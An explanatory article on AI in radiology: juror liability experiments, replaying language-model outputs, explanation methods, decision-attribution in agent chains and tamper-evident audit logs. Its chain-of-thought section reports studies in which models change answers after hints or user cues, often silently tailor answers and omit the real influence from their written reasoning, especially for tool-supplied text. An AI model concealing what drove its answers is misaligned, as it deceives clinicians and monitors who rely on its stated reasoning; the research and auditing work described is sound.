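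The first opinion has little value unless it is independent of the AI, and the German radiologists' was only partly independent. The worklist showed the "normal" tags beforehand, so a radiologist who opened an untagged examination already knew that the AI had not cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement in which two radiologists read each mammogram and saw the AI results only at a joint meeting afterwards.

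Such independence is difficult in emergency head CT. The tool is often meant to move suspicious scans to the top of the list, and a radiologist who sees a scan move up can guess why. The hospital could hide the label and the marked spot until the radiologist has entered a provisional reading, but it cannot hide the new order without losing the speed it bought the tool for. The software has to lock the provisional reading before it reveals the AI's result, because a reading that can still be edited afterwards cannot prove what the radiologist thought at the time.

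### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the largest test of such cases in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes two stories. In one the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other an abnormality in the chest, after which treatment came late and the patient died.

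The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In the first, nobody used AI. In two others, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two, the AI had found it. In one version of each pair, participants were told how often the AI was wrong.

The team's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used only the brain bleed case. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at the emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan, but the radiologist finds no bleed. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. The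 others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), all participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, which the instructions defined as the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
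|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | just over 56% |
| 2025: the AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025: the AI missed it too, error rate given | about a third |
| 2025: the AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| 2026: the AI flagged it, one reading with AI | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| 2026: the AI flagged it, readings before and with AI | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

The radiologist therefore fared about 17 percentage points worse with jurors after a correct flag than with no AI, and a second reading improved the result by about 22 points. Allowing only for chance in groups of this size, the true benefit could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The experiment also can't show what produced the benefit, because the second version added both another look at the scan and an opinion formed without AI. The preprint acknowledges that the early opinion may be what counts. This matters to hospitals, which could record a first impression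 without requiring a full second reading.

These results show how a single field in the decision record could change a trial. Suppose our radiologist did read the scan before the flag appeared, but the software kept only the signed report. The jury would hear the account that produced the 75% result, although the account that produced the 53% result was true. If the display field showed that the flag never reached the radiologist's screen, the case would look more like the one without AI. An accurate record could also lose the case for the defence, by proving that the radiologist saw the correct flag, read the scan only once and dismissed the flag.

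### Which error rate to put beside the flag

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward both radiologists who dismissed a flag and those who agreed with an all-clear. The first group benefits from a high false discovery rate (the share of the tool's flags that are wrong), and the second from a low false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong), because trusting a reliable all-clear seems reasonable. The rates in the 2025 experiment were 50% and 1%, respectively, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

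Real tools may give the defence a weaker argument. The weakest tool in the Stockholm study came close to the experiment's 50%. But most of the best tool's flags were right, so jurors might think a radiologist who dismissed one should have looked harder.

The false omission rate is easy to misread because it can be low even when a tool misses many bleeds. In the Stockholm counts, it was 0.5% for the best tool and 1.8% for the weakest, which missed 68 of the 176 bleeds. The weakest tool's rate was low mainly because more than 95% of the scans showed no bleed. Even a tool that never flagged anything would have been wrong on fewer than 5% of its all-clears. A patient's expert would point this out, so the entry should include the counts behind the rates and describe the patients they come from. It should use the counts available on the day, since an error rate the hospital calculated a year later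 doesn't show what the radiologist could have known.

### From the vignette to the courtroom

Other experiments show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, physicians who followed it scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and found scores of 5.45 and 4.74. The gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, perhaps because people had grown more used to AI's mistakes or because the samples differed.

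In both US samples, rejecting advice to use an unusual dose gave the physician no clear advantage over following it. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The German physicians also rated a physician who rejected standard advice as less reasonable (5.31 against 6.03). The problem may therefore not be confined to laypeople, and hospitals in countries without juries could face it too.

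These percentages don't predict how often patients will win. Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, reviewed 6,779 closed US claims. Only 515 went to trial, and the defence won 477 of those, or 92.6%. In the table above, patients won at least half the time in every version of the vignettes except the one with an error rate. Real defendants bring experts, and insurers can settle the cases they expect to lose. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the researchers changed one part of the story and held the rest constant. But Tobia and colleagues note that real jurors would hear one expert in favour of taking the AI's advice and one against it, which might weaken the effect. Real jurors also deliberate, while these participants answered alone. Jurors' leanings still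 matter in the majority of claims that end before trial, because lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind.

The vignettes may also understate the radiologist's legal risk, because participants read a description, while a real jury might see the scan with the AI's mark on the bleed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

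Jurors may also shift blame from the tool to the people around it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 US participants to divide fault among a victim, the user of a generative AI system, its deployer and the AI itself. A third of them blamed the AI to some degree. When they then learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the user, who in a hospital would be the patient and the radiologist. A few participants also changed their verdicts after learning how the law would divide the compensation, and tended to justify the change with a new argument or an assumption about the facts. A detailed record would leave less room for such assumptions.

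### Defensive medicine

If a correct flag on file makes a missed bleed harder to defend, radiologists have a reason to agree with flags they believe are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind both juror experiments, makes this argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then face anxiety and further tests, and everyone pays through higher health spending. This is defensive medicine, in which doctors order care to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than because the patient needs it.

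*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested experimentally whether the record itself has this effect. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times with results from a sham AI. In one session they believed that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the researchers would delete them. For the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time when they believed the results would be kept and 80.5% when they believed the results would be deleted. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of 40. Without any AI the figure was 51.4%, so seeing the false alarm mattered far more than whether it would stay on file. The radiologists also faced no real lawsuit,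 which could have made the record's effect look smaller than it is.

Radiologists who work with these tools describe themselves differently. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 users of a brain-bleed tool, 3.1% said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But people can distrust a flag and still order another scan to be safe, and in the ear-image study clinicians adopted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the cases where it differed from their own. It remains uncertain how clinicians respond under a real threat of litigation. Wong and colleagues cite research on three US states that made malpractice suits harder to win, which found no drop in CT and MRI scans. A liability shield like the one the American Medical Association proposes may therefore not end defensive scanning.

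Deleting the AI's results would remove the pressure, if the small experiment is right, but would also destroy the evidence that could clear a radiologist who never saw the flag. Recording a first opinion keeps the evidence and seems to make disagreement safer. Bernstein concedes in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that it adds reading time, and he leaves each practice to decide whether the protection is worth it. The juror experiments measured only how people judge a radiologist who read the scan twice. They did not test whether that radiologist would also order fewer unnecessary scans.

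## Whether the record shows why the system made its recommendation

The patient's lawyer may ask why the tool raised the flag as well as why the radiologist dismissed it. The hypothetical entry for the head CT records a score of 0.63 and a location in the left temporal lobe, but not what in the image triggered the flag. The tool may have responded to the bleed or to a calcification beside it. If it responded to the calcification, it flagged a scan that did show a bleed, but for the wrong reason, and the radiologist's decision to dismiss the flag as calcification looks less careless.

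A record might support three claims about the system: that it produced this output, that it would produce the same output again, and that a particular thing caused the output. The stored output shows what the system produced, provided nobody has altered the entry. To find out whether the system would produce it again, someone has to replay the decision with the same version and input. A successful replay does not show what caused the output, because the tool would score this scan 0.63 every time whether it was responding to blood or to calcifications.

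### Running it again

If the hospital uses a language model to draft the radiology report, replay is much harder than it is for an image classifier. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Engineers can also fix the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random draws.

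Recording the prompt and seed and setting the temperature to zero usually doesn't guarantee an identical replay. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The software blogger Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that answers differ mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that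 a fixed seed can't prevent this, because it controls only the random draw. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. In the tests in *LLM-42* (2026), once one token had changed, the rest of the text quickly diverged. In principle, a draft report could mention a possible bleed when the servers are quiet and omit it when they are busy.

A model's arithmetic can be repeated exactly if the record is detailed enough. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran models on ordinary serving software. The results matched to the last bit when the reruns used the same type of chip, software versions, number format for the weights, division of the model among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial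 sums in whatever order they finished. Most of the matching conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the only extra item to log for each pass through the model is the batch size. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results, so a hospital could replay one patient's case without keeping the data of everyone who shared the batch.

Cankaya names batch size as the one condition that varies during operation, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found another. Servers save time by storing their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when a later request begins the same way. The study sent each request alone, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, in 80 multi-step tasks in which a model used software tools. Repeated runs matched in every token and every probability when reuse was switched off. With it on, stored and fresh calculations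 led to different outputs in 37.4% of the tasks for one model with 16-bit weights. Compressing the weights to four bits raised this to 82.5%. Most models that organisations run on their own machines have compressed weights, so a hospital that keeps its assistant in-house for privacy may see outputs differ at the higher rate.

When the researchers restored the stored calculations to their earlier state, the outputs repeated exactly. The answer therefore depended partly on calculations left over from earlier requests, which a log of this request alone would not contain. On school mathematics problems, some right answers became wrong and some wrong answers became right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A hospital that monitored only its assistant's accuracy would not notice that individual patients were getting different results.

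Engineers can also remove these differences instead of recording their causes. *CoRun* (2026) ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and every output matched, even when tokens were drawn at random with a fixed seed. The outputs were at most eight tokens long, far shorter than a radiology report, but the probability of every chosen token also matched exactly. *Vosti* (2026) stresses that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough if the scheduler or the cache feeds it something different. Repeatable modes can also slow a server. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, although the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

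None of this helps if the provider has replaced the model without saying so. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) retested DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and got a very different result from an earlier team. One possible reason is that the service had updated the model in between, but Young could not confirm this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that new drivers, libraries or chips can change a model's outputs even when the model stays the same. Cankaya measured shifts of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values after major library updates. The hospital therefore has to record the serving software and chips along with the model's version.

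A failed replay is hard to interpret. If the new draft differs from the stored one, somebody may have altered the entry, the provider may have changed the model, or the server may have been busier that night. Mahale deals with this by replaying cases with nothing changed, measuring how often the results differ anyway, and disregarding any effect smaller than that. An investigator could also run the disputed case a hundred times and count how many drafts omitted the bleed. A court would probably learn more from that count than from a single replay that matched the stored draft exactly. Forty omissions would mean the hospital's tool had a serious weakness, while one would look like a rare accident.

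### Attributions that disagree

Software that explains predictions usually uses feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) reviews the common methods. SHAP calculates the shares with a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. LIME makes many small random changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that most affected the score.

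These methods can contradict one another. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan, and SHAP ranks the applicant's debts first while LIME ranks a short employment history first. The lender then has to decide which explanation to send. LIME can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision, because its random changes differ from run to run. Pathak cites researchers who built models that made biased predictions for which SHAP gave harmless-looking explanations.

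Pathak also describes a bank's fraud detector that was 98.46% accurate. On the day auditors came, 23% of its decisions fell below the threshold for an adequate explanation, as did 62% in the riskiest category. This is one researcher's account of one unnamed system, scored with the researcher's own measure, and a different threshold would have given different percentages. Explanations score higher on this measure when they account for much of the prediction, stay stable over time, and agree between SHAP and LIME. Disagreement between the two methods is a useful warning, but they can agree without either having found the cause. For the head CT, a heat map could show that the tool relied on the left temporal lobe, but if the bleed and the calcification lie side by side, the same patch of colour would cover both.

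### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Storing this text as the reason for the recommendation would be justified only if the text were a faithful explanation, meaning an accurate account of what caused the output.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The best-known early results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

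Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for a supposed leak of the answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. A clinical assistant is much more likely to encounter a colleague's opinion or its own earlier draft than a leaked answer key.

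These figures don't establish that reasoning has become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for counting a mention was looser. The scoring method alone can make a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, an AI judge found that the reasoning mentioned the hint 68.3% of the time, while a method that began with a keyword search gave 98.9%. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the changes in answers may have come from the same kind of chance variation that makes replays unreliable.

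Young's rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. If the hospital keeps only the answer shown on screen, it will lose most of the mentions in the reasoning.

An AI assistant in a hospital would get much of its information from records it looks up, and a model's written reasoning seems less likely to disclose the influence of information obtained that way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including some of the largest with public weights. They gave each model evidence of a user's leanings, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. Among answers that matched those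 leanings, they checked how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the same text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

Some of the answers may have matched the user's leanings by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm side without the cue, but they could not eliminate it. Political leanings also differ greatly from old radiology reports, but the finding is directly relevant to the earlier example of a drafting agent that finds a calcification in an old report and drops the bleed, because the decisive text there also comes from a tool. Telling the models to say how each source had shaped their answers didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent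 tailoring became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

Planted hints are unusual, and tests on ordinary questions give lower rates of unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in up to 13% of cases for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. However, the test catches only reasoning that ends in a contradiction, so a model that consistently relied on something it never mentioned would pass.

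There is also evidence that a model can settle on its answer before it writes its reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal values to predict whether it would use a hint, before it had written any reasoning. Their predictions were as good as those of an AI monitor that read the entire reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A long calculation of a drug dose may therefore deserve more trust than three sentences justifying a yes or no.

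Even an unfaithful explanation can help the person who reads it. In a vignette study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, explanations helped physicians catch a model's errors, plausibly because they gave the physicians something to check. If a draft report says there is a bright area in the left temporal lobe, the radiologist can look there and catch the error if nothing is there, whether or not that sentence describes what drove the model. This benefit depends on the reader having the evidence at hand. When Gema and colleagues tested an AI monitor that had no evidence beyond the conversation, the reasoning text slightly improved its detection of answers tailored to a cue in the user's message, but made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool.

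The hospital should keep any explanation it shows to a radiologist and label it as written by the system. A court deciding whether the radiologist acted reasonably will want to know what the explanation said, even if it was wrong about why the system made its recommendation.

### Finding the step that made the difference

To establish a cause, an investigator has to change something and see whether the outcome changes. For the head-CT tool, that could mean digitally removing the calcification and running the tool again on the edited scan. When a system takes many steps, an investigator who changes an earlier step also has to decide what happens to the later ones. Mahale shows how badly this can go wrong, using an artificial four-step chain whose true causes are known.

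Each step gives a 0 or a 1. One step is a retrieval, which in the hospital might fetch an old report, and its value is a coin toss. The last step is a tool call, such as drafting the new report, which copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. Two other coin tosses, one before the retrieval and one after it, have no effect on anything. The result is the average of the retrieval and tool call values. In the run that Mahale analyses, both values were 1, so the result was 1.

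Measuring a step's effect by rerunning the system from that step can give an irrelevant step the same score as one that matters. The method lets the step and everything after it choose again, then compares the average result with the original. Rerunning from the retrieval lowers the result from 1 to an average of 0.5, an effect of −0.5. But the irrelevant step before it also gets −0.5, because rerunning from there makes the retrieval choose again too. Mahale proves that the two figures are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

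An investigator can correct for this by changing one step and reusing the original run's random draws in the later steps. The irrelevant step then has no effect, because the retrieval comes out as it did before. The retrieval's effect is still −0.5, because changing the retrieval to 0 usually changes the tool call too. The investigator can also hold the later steps' actions fixed to isolate the changed step's direct effect on the result.

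| Step | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps reuse their random draws | Later actions held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant step after the retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reusing the draws gives every irrelevant step an effect of exactly zero, but a relevant step can also have an effect of zero. In about one in ten runs, the tool call reverses the retrieval. In one such run, the retrieval gives 1, the tool call gives 0, and the result is 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0 and reuses the draw, the tool call gives 1 and the result is still 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect, with the tool call held fixed, is 0.25 in size, but its effect through the tool call is equal and opposite, so the two cancel out.

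An exact zero of this kind requires the two paths to have equal weight, but an effect can also look much smaller than it is when the weights are unequal. If the retrieval counted for 40% of the result and the tool call for 60%, the retrieval's effect on such a run would be 0.1, compared with 0.5 on an ordinary run. The one-in-ten rate comes from the numbers Mahale chose, and nobody knows how often real systems behave this way.

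An effect of zero can also mean that the rerun didn't change the step's output. A step that always makes the same choice in the same situation will show no effect when rerun, however decisive it was. The head-CT classifier would show no effect for this reason, because it gives the same score every time. Mahale therefore wants every effect reported with how often the rerun changed the step's output. If the output never changes, the investigator has to force a different one, for instance by replacing "suspected bleed" with "no bleed", and see what the later agents do.

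Even good measurements may not settle which component to blame. Mahale compared two rules on 60 runs of the chain. The first, from earlier work by Shah, is meant to find where the outcome became inevitable. It selects the last step with a clear effect, which was the tool call in every run. The second is meant to find the step whose own choice made the difference. It selects the step with the largest effect when later steps reuse their draws, which was the retrieval in 52 runs. If different companies supplied the retrieval and drafting agents, each could cite the rule under which the other was at fault.

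Running any of these tests afterwards requires information that ordinary logs leave out. Mahale sets out twelve requirements, grouped into levels. Most monitoring tools already let an investigator recover the steps of a decision in order. The investigator can answer questions about cause only at the next level, which allows them to change one step and rerun the rest under the original conditions.

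The most important requirement at that level is to make every random draw recoverable from the identity of the run and the step, regardless of the text the model is processing. With the original draws, an investigator could see that the tool call had reversed the retrieval and would know not to take the zero at face value. This takes no extra effort if engineers design it in from the start, but they can't add it later.

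The most demanding requirement is to store the probabilities from which the model drew each token. Changing the old report changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so the same random draw may select a different word. In Mahale's simulations of a modest change, the two runs chose the same word 82% of the time with a method that used the stored probabilities. Reusing the draw alone produced the same word as little as 0.4% of the time with a large vocabulary.

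Besides the serving software and whatever the agents looked up, the record has to identify the tools that are unsafe to run again, so that nobody testing an old decision accidentally orders a real drug. Finally, a fixed rule, rather than another model, has to turn the system's output into the result being explained. For the hospital, the rule could check whether the draft report contains a bleed finding. The analysis would then explain the draft but not the signed report, because no one can rerun the radiologist's review.

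Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether monitoring tools' records of live systems identify the steps that caused a decision, but did not run it because no live regulated system was available. The methods have worked on artificial chains with known answers. No provider has yet tried to meet the twelve requirements.

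## Keeping the record: integrity, retention and access

All of these tests, and any ordinary reading of the entry, depend on the entry still existing unchanged. In the head-CT case, the hospital might want to change it to show that the radiologist spent longer than nine seconds on the marked image, and the vendor might want to change it to show that the flag arrived earlier. The *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) from HHS, the US health department, warns that hackers or malevolent insiders can cover their tracks if nobody protects the audit logs. Tamper-evident storage lets others detect changes to the logs, though it can't stop people from trying to make them.

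### How a changed entry shows

In a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it. For the invented head-CT entry, number 4417, the software computes a hash from the entry's text and the hash of entry 4416, then stores the result. It uses that result to compute the hash of entry 4418, and so on to the newest entry. If someone later changes "9 seconds" to "90 seconds", entry 4417 no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash too, entry 4418 no longer matches, so they have to recompute every later hash as well.

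*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, includes a checker that recomputes the log's hash chain from the beginning and reports the first break. It also identifies the break as a missing entry number, a link to the wrong predecessor or an altered entry. But anyone with full access to the log can alter an entry and recompute every hash from there on, which takes an ordinary computer only seconds for a million hashes, and the new chain will pass the check. The forgery can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of the newest hash from before the change.

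A Merkle tree makes it much quicker to check a single entry. In a log of four entries, A to D, the software first hashes each entry. It then hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two combined hashes into one, called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines that with the hash for A and B, and checks that the result matches the root.

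With 1,048,576 entries, the first round of pairing leaves 524,288 hashes and the twentieth leaves only the root. Proving that entry 4417 is included takes one neighbouring hash per round, for a total of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the hospital's copy of the entry differs from the logged one by a single character, the calculation produces a different root.

With a chain, the same check needs a hash for every later entry, or about 17 MB for an entry halfway along. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives a comparison for a log of 80 million events, where a chain might need 800 MB and the paper's tree needed 3 KB. The tree also suits medical records because the proof contains only hashes of other entries, so an expert can check one patient's entry without receiving anyone else's.

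An inclusion proof ties an entry to one particular root, and a dishonest operator could build a new tree with a new root every week. *RFC 9162*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, therefore defines a second proof, which shows that a newer tree begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order, so the operator has only added entries. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes. A hospital that saved the root on the night of the scan could ask for this proof a year later, and a vendor that had altered entry 4417 in the meantime could not produce it.

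### Who holds the root

Proving whether the record has changed depends on who has the old root and whether others believe them. A digital signature helps show that the root is genuine. The vendor signs each root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, so the vendor can't later disown the root. The public key has to come from a separate, trusted channel, because a forger could sign a false root and send their own public key with it.

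A signature doesn't show when the vendor signed, so the vendor can send the root to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the patients. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging AI agents' actions, proposes "qualified" timestamps, which come from providers that meet the requirements of EU law. EU law presumes that data with a qualified timestamp is intact. With such a timestamp on file, nobody could write an entry in month 24 and pass it off as one from the night of the scan.

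Outside help matters most when the company that keeps the log is a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that Amazon's logging service CloudTrail protects logs with hashes but requires everyone to trust Amazon as the operator. In the head-CT case, the patient may sue both the hospital and the vendor. As a simple precaution, the two can exchange roots, since each would have an interest in exposing the other's changes. The patient might still suspect them of colluding, which is a reason to use an independent service as well.

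A longer interval between roots also gives the vendor more time to alter entries undetected. If the vendor sends out a root once a day at midnight, it can alter an entry made at 02:17 for almost 22 hours without leaving a trace. With hourly roots, it would lose that ability within an hour, long before the patient's second scan revealed the mistake.

Hashes can show that an entry is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage, which blocks changes to a file or its deletion before a set date, reduces the risk of losing entries. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the newest hash in such storage, and a hospital could keep the entries there too. An insider with full privileges and physical access to the disks may still get around a software-only lock, so a second copy held by another party is worth having.

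### What an intact log leaves open

A log can pass all these checks and still contain false entries. If the AI server's clock was wrong, or a colleague was using the radiologist's account, the chain will preserve the error. Crosby and Wallach's method protects an event only after it has been logged correctly. They assume that whoever submits an event behaves correctly at that moment, and concede that a malicious submitter could insert garbage.

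Some decisions may also never have reached the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that its hash-chain check detects changed or reordered entries but accepts an empty log or one missing its most recent entries. A copy of the newest hash kept outside the log would show that recent entries had been removed, and consecutive numbering would show a gap in the middle. Neither would show that the tool had analysed a scan if the software never created an entry. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no entries have gone missing since they were logged.

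To find decisions that were never logged, someone has to compare the log with a count from another system. If the image archive sent the tool 4,000 head scans in a month and the AI server holds 3,988 entries, the twelve missing entries need an explanation. This comparison needs no cryptography, and a hospital could run it every night.

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator, with valid proofs for both. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. The two versions have different roots, though, so the hospital and the regulator would discover the deception if they compared roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, so a hospital gains very little from tamper-evident storage if it never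 asks for a proof.

### Between the decision and the disk

An entry can also disappear before any of these protections apply. When software writes a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing them to disk. Suppose the flag appears on the worklist at 02:17:02 and the AI server loses power one second later. The radiologist may have seen the flag, but the restarted server has no record of it, so the tool appears to have found nothing.

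*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) shows that this can't be avoided if the software releases a decision before storing the evidence. Beshane's prototype can either return the decision at once, with a signed receipt stating that the entry is not yet safely stored, or wait until the computer confirms that the entry is on the disk. Beshane measured how much waiting slowed the prototype on a single Apple computer handling four streams of requests.

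| What the software does before it returns the decision | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, keeps no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Writes and signs an entry, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Writes and signs an entry, and waits for the disk | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

Waiting made each decision more than a hundred times slower, which could rule it out for a payment network, but the delay is trivial for a hospital. The tool in the invented entry took more than two minutes to analyse the scan, and 242 requests a second comes to about 20 million a day. The prototype checked requests against one simple rule and ran no neural network, but that hardly affects the time needed to write to a disk. It also stored everything on one machine, so a confirmed entry would survive a power cut but not the destruction of the disk.

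If a write to the log fails, the prototype stops instead of continuing with a gap in its numbering. That protects the log, but in an emergency department a full disk would switch off bleed detection. A hospital would do better to keep showing flags, mark the affected period as unrecorded and alert someone immediately.

If the hospital's own software keeps the signed receipts, the hospital can also present one and require the vendor to produce the matching entry. The vendor could not then claim that the tool never processed the scan. Beshane warns that the operator can still suppress entries for which nobody holds a receipt.

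### How long each record has to last

The legal periods differ widely, partly because legislators set them for different purposes.

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, kept by providers and deployers | At least six months, and as long as suits the system's purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
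| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Security policies and the records its security rules require; lawyers disagree about audit logs | Six years from creation or from when the document was last in effect, whichever is later |
| California employment rules | Employment records, including automated-decision data | At least four years |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Deadlines for suing; no duty to keep records | Three years from when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable; normally no claim more than ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear |

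The AI Act periods come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Six months is a minimum that other laws can change, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which normally include medical devices, the deployer's duty to keep logs starts on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. That is eight months later than for uses such as hiring. Banks must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

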